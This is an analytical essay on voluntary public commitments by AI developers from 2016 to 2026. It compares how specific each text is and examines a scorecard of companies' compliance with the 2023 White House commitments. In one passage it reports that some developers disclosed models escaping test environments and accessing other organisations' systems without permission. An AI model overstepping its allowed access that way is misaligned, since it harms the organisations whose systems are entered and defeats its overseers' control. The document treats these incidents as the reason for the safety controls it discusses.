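# Voluntary commitments by AI developers to open research and public dialogue, and whether they change development

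## What the promises are about and what would count as an effect

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. AI developers have made many since 2016, some alone, some jointly and some at a government's request. Many of these promises concern safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed a pledge to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Other promises commit a company to study how AI affects society, ask outsiders what they want from it, or publish facts that only the company holds.

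An early promise of this second sort came in September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind launched the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Its members endorse eight tenets, listed in the Partnership's *Tenets*. The third commits them to "open research and dialogue" on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the Partnership, gave the reason in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said companies were competing for slightly better algorithms, and research on the social consequences had not kept pace. The organisation still described itself as upholding the tenets in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

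That sentence specifies no number of studies, no deadline and no person responsible. The Partnership's other early statements are slightly more specific. On its *About Us* page, the Partnership on AI undertook to pay for "objective third-party studies" and to examine AI's effect on jobs. Terah Lyons, its executive director, testified that one of its first working groups dealt with the labour impacts of automation. A reader could therefore fairly expect a member company to carry out or fund some research on questions like jobs and bias, to publish it even when the findings were embarrassing (otherwise "open" means little), and to discuss it with people who disagree.

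The reader could not expect the company to change a product. The members come closer to that in the fourth tenet, where they call for AI research to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, but they name no procedure for holding them to account. Lawyers may be part of the reason the wording is loose. Horvitz told Xconomy that during the drafting he sensed "some legal review" of what the words would mean for business, though he did not think anyone felt the result was a compromise.

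### Research, consultation and disclosure

"Research and dialogue" runs together activities that a company can take up or neglect separately, and later pledges have added a further one, disclosure.

In open research, a company publishes its methods and findings, including unwelcome ones, so that outsiders can check them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index on the tasks that people and businesses give Claude. With its September 2025 report, Anthropic released the underlying data so that others could study AI's economic effects independently. One finding was that price seemed to have only a weak influence on which tasks businesses automated, and an economist who doubts this can use the data to test it.

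Public consultation covers any organised way of asking people outside the company what an AI system should do, from surveys to citizens' panels, in which a recruited group discusses a question before answering it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey that asks people how AI is changing their work and what they would ideally want from it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes the first results. The survey only just qualifies as consultation, because it asks about people's hopes for AI in general, and the answers do not translate easily into instructions for a particular model.

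Disclosure is information that a company makes public about its systems, their use or their effects. The most familiar form is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and risks. Another form is usage data, which are anonymised, aggregated records of what people use an AI system for. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers agreed at the summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, to publish such data to help policymakers and researchers understand AI's impact on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the signatories and gives the next summit, planned for Geneva in 2027, as the deadline.

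The categories overlap, since open research can use usage data, but they are still worth keeping apart. A chart of the ten most common uses of a chatbot is disclosure. If the company does not explain how it sorted the conversations, nobody can check the chart, so it is not open research. The company also hasn't consulted anyone by publishing it.

### Why companies make them

In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (2020), Schiff, Biddle and colleagues examined 88 AI ethics documents from governments, companies and nonprofit organisations, and identified six possible motives for producing them. Organisations may want to do good, gain an advantage over competitors, plan changes in their own conduct, influence the world around them (including its laws), look responsible, or look like leaders. Schiff and colleagues stress that one document can serve several motives, that stated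 motives may differ from real ones, and that a company seeking advantage may also be sincere.

Four practical reasons for making promises about research and dialogue come up most often. The first is reputation, since a company known for candour may face fewer protests and boycotts and can present its products as trustworthy. The second is staffing. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) lists retaining highly skilled employees among the potential benefits of putting ethics principles to work, and the same reasoning applies to recruiting them. Third, companies want shared standards, because it is awkward for one firm to decide alone how to test for bias or how to explain a model's decision to a doctor. Developing and sharing "best practices" was the Partnership's first stated goal. Fourth, companies may adopt a voluntary code to pre-empt stricter laws or to prepare for laws they expect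 anyway.

### Four levels of effect

Suppose a company makes a promise of this kind. It could make a difference at four levels:

1. Statements: what the company says in public, in speeches, principles and pledges.
2. Disclosures: what it publishes about its systems and their effects.
3. Procedures: how it works internally, including who sees which data, who must review a product and who can delay a launch.
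4. Systems: what it builds or releases, including what it decides to hold back.

A promise can change one of these without changing the next. Sociologists of organisations call this "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found it in technology companies through interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The paper distinguishes formal policies that have little relation to daily work from policies that staff follow but that are only loosely tied to their intended outcome. Critics often call the first gap "ethics washing". *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) counts publishing high-level principles as ethics washing only when the company fails to turn them into regular practice.

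The gap between procedures and systems is easier to overlook, because a new review process looks like an achievement to outsiders and often to the company's own staff. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in US technology companies. They had often made reviews, documentation and technical tools routine, but they had much less success in changing what the product teams built, because they had no authority over the products. They did best when they presented an ethical concern as a matter of product quality or regulatory compliance, and concerns that fitted neither description tended to have no effect. A new procedure is therefore weak evidence that a company's systems have changed.

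The levels are easier to tell apart with a hypothetical example, such as a developer that promises to publish an annual study of how its AI affects jobs.

What the company says changes first. Executives who used to talk only about productivity begin to mention lost jobs as well. Such statements are easy to make, but they may have some value. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, a 2026 paper on AI's environmental effects, argues that even a commitment adopted as a branding exercise can give employees leverage. In the invented company, an economist who wants access to customer records can now point to a public promise.

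The company then publishes the study, which is an effect on disclosure. The study could be valuable, because Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (August 2026) described a lack of detailed, timely and impartial data on how AI is affecting American workers, a lack that extends to the federal government. But if the study reports the hours that customers saved and omits the clerical jobs they cut, the company has technically kept its promise while telling the public rather little. A better test of its openness is whether it still publishes in the first year when the results are bad.

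Producing the study also requires internal procedures for hiring researchers, giving them access to usage data and deciding who approves the text. A company can have these procedures for years without the further rule needed to connect the research with development. Such a rule might require a product team to answer the study's findings in writing before it launches a tool for a given occupation.

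Suppose the study finds that call centres using the company's customer-service tool have stopped hiring trainees. The company then redesigns the tool to draft replies for a trainee to check and send, instead of answering customers directly. If the finding was the reason for the redesign, this would be an effect on the system, which is the most demanding kind. If engineers were going to make the change anyway because human checking reduced errors, the promise had no effect at this level, even though the change would look like a response to the study in the next annual report.

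One complication is the behaviour document, a developer's written statement of how its model should act, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Publishing it is disclosure, but if the developer also trains a model to follow it, a change in wording can alter the system. A public consultation that influences the text may therefore change both the document and the system. A promise can also have an effect through people outside the company, as when a legislator reads the jobs study and drafts a law that then changes the product.

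### The counterfactual problem

The answer in the call-centre case depended on what the company would have done without its promise. This alternative is called the counterfactual, and the effect of a promise is the difference between it and what the company actually did. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they have to rely on substitutes, each of which can mislead.

The simplest test is whether the company kept its word, but a company may promise what it already planned to do. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI systems in use, treats this as the defining limit of self-regulation, which formalises what willing companies already do and binds only those that sign. Comparing the company's conduct before and after the promise helps somewhat, since a study already in preparation can hardly be a result of the promise. But competitors' products, press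 attitudes and the law also change over the same months.

Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign brings in a different difficulty, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Take ten signatories and ten other developers, again invented. Eight of the signatories publish a jobs study, and three of the others do. It looks as if the promise produced five extra studies. But if seven of the signatories already had a study under way, it produced one. In general,

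observed gap = effect of the promise on the signatories + gap that would have existed anyway,

and in this example the second term accounts for four of the five studies. The error can run the other way too. If companies outside the pledge copy the signatories, the gap shrinks and the promise looks weaker than it was. A promise may also have its effect later, by making it embarrassing to drop a practice that the company would otherwise have abandoned when money got tight.

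Real companies show signs of the same problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The seven that signed in the first round averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the promises better. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, but Wang and colleagues note that the market encourages this anyway. They recommend that companies report on each promise after six months and make clear whether they did anything they would not otherwise have done. That would help, although readers would still be relying on each company's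 own account of what it would have done without the promise.

Selection can distort research findings as well as the list of signatories. The US Department of Labor has been seeking voluntary agreements with large companies to share data on AI and employment. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* of May 2026 warns that firms where the effects on staff are most sensitive may decline. The data would then make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, even if every participant reported honestly.

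### What each kind of evidence can reach

No single kind of evidence covers all four levels in AI companies. Scorecards like the one for the White House promises produce a compliance score, the share of a commitment's checkable points that a company can be shown to have met. They compare a company's statements with its disclosures, and cover its procedures only as far as the company has chosen to describe them. A zero from Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate public documentation, but the company may have done the work without documenting it publicly. Counts of what company researchers publish measure only disclosure, and a topic may be missing because nobody studied it or because somebody blocked it.

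Insiders and outside partners can describe procedures, such as who approves a paper, and sometimes the reasons behind a product decision, but few are available to interview. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Experiments in which researchers train a model on the public's answers can show a change in the system itself, but the model may not be one that the company sells. When a product changes after someone publishes research, the change is in the released system, but it is hard to establish what caused it. Voluntary codes in other industries can offer evidence on all four levels, because some are old enough for researchers to have followed members and non-members over many years, but they bear on AI only by analogy.

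## What the commitments say, from 2016 to December 2026

A promise is easiest to check when it names an action, a date and a measurable result, and lets someone outside the company examine the evidence behind what the company publishes. "We care about AI's effect on jobs" has none of these features. "By 1 March we will publish the share of customers' tasks that our AI completes without human help, and a university will audit the figures" has all four. The promises AI developers have made since 2016 fall between these two examples. They have become more specific, but most of the added detail concerns safety controls, and much less concerns research or dialogue.

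### The Partnership's tenets and OpenAI's Charter

The companies behind the Partnership on AI gave outsiders a larger place in their 2016 tenets than developers have in any joint commitment since. Four of the eight tenets concern outsiders. One covers open research and dialogue, and in another members undertake to "educate and listen to the public" and to seek feedback on what the organisation works on. The other two cover accountability to stakeholders and giving other businesses a voice. Safety takes up part of the sixth tenet, in which members promise to work towards technology that is robust and "operates within secure constraints", and to oppose uses that would violate human rights.

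The verbs are weak, though. Members "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, and within them they "seek" and "strive", so a company that tries and fails has still kept its commitment. The need for direct competitors to agree on one text may be enough to explain this wording. The evidence that lawyers weakened it is thin. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft co-chair, told Xconomy that he felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, while other companies seemed to review the text at different levels. He thought he noticed lawyers' review during the drafting, but he gave no example of a sentence it had changed. Horvitz had more concrete plans than the tenets contain. He thought the Partnership might ask, or pay outside researchers to ask, how companies should identify bias in their data. If the tenets had included that question, a reader could later have looked for the answer.

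OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory, and no other company signed it. OpenAI promised in the Charter to provide public goods that would help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. At the time, this meant publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

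So OpenAI promised to provide public goods by publishing research, but announced in advance that it would publish less. This makes the promise very hard to break, because OpenAI can publish a lot or a little and still be acting as it said it would. In February 2019, OpenAI quoted the passage to justify withholding the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text. Still, the Charter gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, so a reader could fairly accuse OpenAI of departing from the publishing clause only when it withholds information for commercial reasons. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both the competitive landscape and safety.

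In the Charter's most specific promise, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI gave nobody outside the company a role in deciding whether that condition had been met.

### The White House commitments and the G7 code of 2023

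On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024.

In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model. It would cover what the model can do, where it falls short, which safety tests the company ran and how the model affects societal risks such as unfairness and bias. This was far more precise than the tenets. Because each report is due when the model is released, a reader can tell when one is late.

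The reporting clause also had two loopholes. Companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they thought disclosing them would be irresponsible. And the clause covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Nearly every leading model since July 2023 needs a report if "current" means that date, but if the frontier moves as models improve, a company needn't report on a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best.

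In the seventh commitment, the companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks, including harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. The commitment omits the word "open", which qualified "research" in the Partnership's tenet, so a company could study bias in its own products, keep every finding to itself and still satisfy the clause. In the explanatory text, the companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and advancing safety research, but they specify no budget, number of studies or date.

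None of the eight commitments amounts to public consultation. The closest is a line in the eighth, under which companies help citizens understand AI's nature, limits and impact, but it gives them no way to respond.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out another gap. The companies promised to release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, "only when intended", but did not explain how they would decide whether to deploy a model or make it open source, meaning free for anyone to download and modify. A common rule would have been hard to agree on, because Meta was already giving away some of its most advanced models and most of the other companies were reluctant to. As a result, the commitments cover what companies disclose and how they test, but not which models they release.

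The companies appointed no outside body to check on them, but anyone can compare the published reports with the list of required contents, as Wang and colleagues later did to score them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, a period that extended beyond the term of the administration that obtained them.

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It started as a request to companies, so it had no signatories at first. Its eleven actions closely follow the White House list and include publishing transparency reports for significant new releases, sharing information about incidents, and giving priority to research on societal, safety and security risks. The G7 went slightly further than the White House on open research by encouraging developers to share their research and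 best practices on reducing risk.

The G7 code also has a standard reporting form, which the White House commitments lack. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare companies more easily, although they have only the companies' own descriptions to compare.

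### Seoul and the words "if at all"

The Seoul pledge of May 2024, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, began with 16 signatories and later had 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their main promise, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to each publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published one by then. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they told the public and gave their reasons.

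The signatories also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds that each company had set for itself in advance. This commitment therefore covers development and deployment as well as documentation.

Two of the eight numbered paragraphs concern outsiders. In paragraph VII the signatories promised to be transparent about how they carried out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They would still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines this clause in the context of the laws of the time and lists several measures that already required developers to share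 some information, including the EU's AI Act and an executive order of President Biden's, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer that briefed a government in 2024 may therefore have had reasons other than the Seoul promise.

In paragraph VIII, each signatory undertook to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, judging whether its framework is adequate and checking that it follows the framework. This commits signatories to disclose how much dialogue they have, but not to have any, so a developer that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so. That admission would still have some value, since a journalist or a legislator could quote it.

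The Seoul text lists research on societal risks among the current best practices that the signatories agreed to follow. This list comes before the numbered paragraphs, none of which is devoted to such research. Political interest had also shifted by the time the frameworks were due. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at the Paris summit emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt.

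### New Delhi and an unpublished framework

At the next summit, in February 2026, companies made a promise much closer to the Partnership's original interests. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon agreed to publish usage data relevant to jobs and skills by the Geneva summit in 2027.

This is the most specific of the joint promises about AI's social and economic effects. It has a named action, a deadline and a product that people can look for. Its weakness is that it has no reported minimum for what a company must publish. One company could publish a breakdown of tasks by occupation and country with the data attached, another could publish a pie chart, and both could say they had delivered. Neither Nolan nor The Asia Group reported that anyone outside the companies would inspect the underlying records. The promise may require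 nothing new of Anthropic, which was releasing data with its Economic Index months before the summit.

In the following months, AI executives at a G7 meeting proposed a common framework for setting standards, under which governments would share some oversight duties with the companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society joined the process and the standards were enforceable.

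In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security in June 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for reviewing new models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before its release. The White House completed the framework in August but did not publish it. A developer that takes part is making a voluntary commitment, but outsiders cannot read the terms, so they cannot tell whether the developer is following them. There may be good security reasons to hide the details of some tests, such as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the terms on which companies take part.

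### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a two-page accord at the White House. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX), according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign this one.

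The fullest account of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
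2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories expected these four layers to give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. But all the reports go to the board, and none of the layers requires an auditor's findings to be published, so the public's confidence would have to rest largely on knowing that an auditor exists. The layers also don't cover research on jobs or bias, or give the public a way to comment.

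Recent events help to explain the emphasis on containing models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected the line about hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

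Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump argued that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, yet the accord's third layer relies on outsiders doing so. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start and not "the only thing we will ever do", and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

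Tom Wheeler (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording supports him, because the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer chose to check one in every thousand of its model's actions for signs of hacking, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the check works as designed. The accord would not oblige the auditor to ask whether one in a thousand is enough.

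Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. Londoño (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The accord's text also gives this view some support, because the companies agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards. If they settled on a shared minimum, an auditor could judge a company against more than its own intentions.

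Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised a narrower problem about the choice of auditor, asking who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so she has a commercial interest in stricter entry requirements. But the reported text does leave a gap, since it requires an auditor to be "independent" without setting out qualifications or a test of independence.

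The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies added some on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

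The new dates strengthen Londoño's case somewhat. Nine weeks after a vague accord, the companies had agreed to steps that a journalist can check with a phone call, and at least the roadmap should be public. Wheeler's objection still applies, because the minimum standards due in January remain internal.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December 2026, the day after the White House deadlines. They began with a meeting in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles gathered leading figures in AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran what it called "further confidential discussions" on the text.

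Press reports differ on whether companies signed the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) does not claim that they did. It refers to people "who have contributed to the development of the Principles", some of them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Contributing to a text does not bind anyone to it, and a participant from a company may not speak for the company. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that "we welcome" the principles, which also falls short of adopting them. On this wording the principles have no known signatories, and it is doubtful whether they are a voluntary commitment at all.

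Constantin (2026) summarised the ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. AI should serve people and the environment, people should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. AI should also be safe, honest and transparent by design. The confidential drafting is in tension with the call for transparency. Confidentiality may have helped rivals to speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which proposals the companies resisted, or whether anyone beyond the invited group had a say. The Ditchley Foundation offered the principles as values and limits against which people might judge their choices, and did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system.

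### How specific the promises are

The table compares the eight published texts by the four features that make a promise checkable. If a text covers many subjects, its entries describe its most specific promise and any clause on research.

| Text | Named action | Date | Measurable result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI tenets (2016) | Open research and dialogue, in general terms | None | None | None, beyond a belief in accountability to stakeholders |
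| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Share safety, policy and standards research; assist a rival close to AGI | None for research; a suggested two-year trigger for assisting | None for research | None |
| White House commitments (2023) | Publish a report with each significant new model; prioritise societal-risk research | At each release; none for research | A list of required contents for reports; none for research | None |
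| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Publish a transparency report with each significant new model | At each release | Expected contents for reports | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Whether the framework exists and covers the listed points | None required; companies explain whether outsiders take part |
| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Publish usage data | Geneva summit, 2027 | Whether data appear; no reported minimum | None reported |
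| Joint Commitment (2026) | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, hold a board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Whether the team, auditor and standards exist | An auditor that the company hires; no duty to publish findings |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The Joint Commitment is the only one with a substantive entry in every column. The public won't necessarily learn the most from it, because a company could meet every deadline and publish only a roadmap. The White House text of 2023 is less specific, but it requires a substantial public document each time a company releases a leading model. Specific wording makes it easier to catch a company breaking a promise, but the promise may still be about something that outsiders never see.

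### From research and dialogue to safety controls?

The promises seem to have moved away from research and dialogue, judging by a simple count. Four of the Partnership's eight tenets concern open research or engagement with outsiders. Two of the eight White House commitments of 2023 concern public reporting and societal research, and two of the eight Seoul paragraphs concern transparency and outside involvement. None of the four promises in the Joint Commitment concerns any of these subjects.

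The count is crude, because it gives equal weight to a sentence about listening to the public and a detailed reporting duty, and because the texts had different hosts. Horvitz and his colleagues set up the Partnership to discuss AI's effects on society, so its tenets are about discussion. Comparing the two White House texts is fairer, since five of the six companies in the 2026 accord (all but xAI) had also signed in 2023. The 2026 text omits the public report and the research on societal risks, leaving only controls. The administration had changed in the meantime, so this may reflect what each White House wanted more than what the companies would have offered. The omission also doesn't cancel the earlier promises.

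At the summits, the promises moved in the opposite direction, from safety frameworks in Seoul to usage data on jobs in New Delhi. Four companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) signed both the New Delhi commitments and the Joint Commitment within eight months. Developers as a group therefore still promise to disclose AI's social effects, though in a different setting from their promises of safety controls. So far, the safety controls have had nearer deadlines.

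The commitments changed partly because the technology did. In 2016 Horvitz worried about classifiers trained on biased data and medical software that could not explain its advice. By 2026 the companies had models that broke into other organisations' computers. This explains why the commitments address a new subject, but not why they promise less openness, since the companies could have promised to publish summaries of their audits.

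The commitments have also come to permit more reasons for secrecy. The Partnership's third tenet has no exceptions. OpenAI's Charter allows less publication for safety and security reasons, the 2023 reporting clause lets companies withhold test results they think it would be irresponsible to disclose, and the Seoul signatories added an exception for sensitive commercial information. Each exception is defensible on its own, since a system card should not include instructions for making a biological weapon, for example, but the company decides when the exception applies.

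Commitments to consult the public have weakened the most. The Partnership's members promised to listen to the public and seek feedback. The 2023 signatories promised to help citizens understand AI, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain whether the public had any part in their risk assessments. The Joint Commitment does not mention consultation. A developer that asks the public how its model should behave does more than any joint commitment since 2016 clearly requires.

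## Scoring companies against their promises and their disclosures

The White House commitments of 2023 are suited to scoring because 16 companies made the same promises, including one to publish reports that anyone can read. Wang and colleagues produced the first comprehensive scorecard for these commitments. The annual Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI developers by how much they disclose, whether or not they promised to. The White House scores are better evidence of whether companies kept their promises, while the Index is more useful for judging change because it covers three years and includes companies that never signed.

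### How eight commitments became thirty points

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no points, using the commitments' own wording. One commitment produced only two points and another seven. Because the companies had rarely specified how much they would do, the researchers also had to write a criterion for each point. For example, the signatories had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and harm. A company earned that point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

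The researchers counted only documents that a company had published itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and other people's analyses, partly out of fairness, so that companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They collected documents by hand and also ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done on each point. For points about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship at the time, such as OpenAI's o1.

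Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and point, and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the criteria left plenty of room for judgement. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion. One point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, and a gap of that size is weak evidence of a real difference between companies.

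### One commitment scored for one company

Public reporting, the sixth commitment, has seven points. In a longer version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give their reasons for each decision. For OpenAI and o1 they were as follows. (Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.)

| What the company should report | Point earned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | OpenAI described them when it announced o1 |
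| Limitations | No | The system card covers safety challenges, but not the model's limitations comprehensively |
| Appropriate uses | No | The usage policies list only prohibited uses |
| Inappropriate uses | Yes | The usage policies list them |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | The system card includes them |
| Societal risks | Yes | The system card covers weapons risks and effects on industries and occupations |
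| Adversarial testing | Yes | The system card includes results from outside testers |

OpenAI earned five of the seven points, or 71 per cent, though some of the scoring decisions could have been different. A reader might reasonably accept the system card's account of safety challenges as a description of limitations, which would raise the score to 86 per cent. The point for societal risks looks generous, because the companies had promised to discuss effects such as fairness and bias, but the reason given for awarding it concerns weapons and occupations. Without that point, the score would be 57 per cent.

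Across all eight commitments OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent.

### Results for the 16 signatories

That was the highest score. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta tied at 67 per cent, IBM got 53, and the others apart from Apple scored between 37 and 50. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

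The average was 53.3 per cent, according to the results section of the published paper. The published abstract, however, has 54 per cent, Wang and colleagues give 52 in the abstract on the journal's website, and the longer version has 53. The individual points in the longer version add up to 256 out of 480, or 53.3 per cent.

The averages for each commitment differ much more:

| Commitment | Number of points | Average score |
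|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing of AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (adversarial testing) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score is inflated because the researchers gave half of the signatories the full four points by default. These companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The overall average also depends on how many parts the researchers divided each commitment into. It would be 49 per cent if the eight commitments counted equally.

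The lowest score, for the security of model weights, is 17 per cent in the published abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. The higher figure results from giving Palantir full marks by default, because as far as the researchers know it does not develop frontier models, and the lower from giving it zero. Both scores are poor, but they are weak evidence of poor security, because a company may have strong protections and prefer not to describe them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that it must be possible to publish something without giving too much away, because each of the three security points was earned by at least one company.

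The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed that September. But Inflection, an early signatory, scored only 37 per cent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in the later round. The other six early signatories averaged 74 per cent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, so membership predicts a high score better than the date of signing does. Membership itself earned a company two points for sharing information, which accounts for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and the other signatories. The rest could reflect the members' greater resources or their longer experience of publishing system cards.

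### Public reporting and research on societal risks

Two of the commitments bear most directly on openness, and their averages are both above half. The individual points are less encouraging.

On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models can do and 15 listed prohibited uses. Twelve described limitations, and 12 described intended uses. Only seven reported on societal risks such as bias, five published evaluations of severe safety risks, and five published results of adversarial testing. Companies earned 86 per cent of the available points for describing the product and its proper use, but 35 per cent for reporting on its risks. Companies had commercial reasons to describe capabilities anyway, and a list of prohibited uses helps protect them.

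The scoring was sometimes strict. Microsoft and Nvidia had both published safety evaluations, but did not get the point because the evaluations did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

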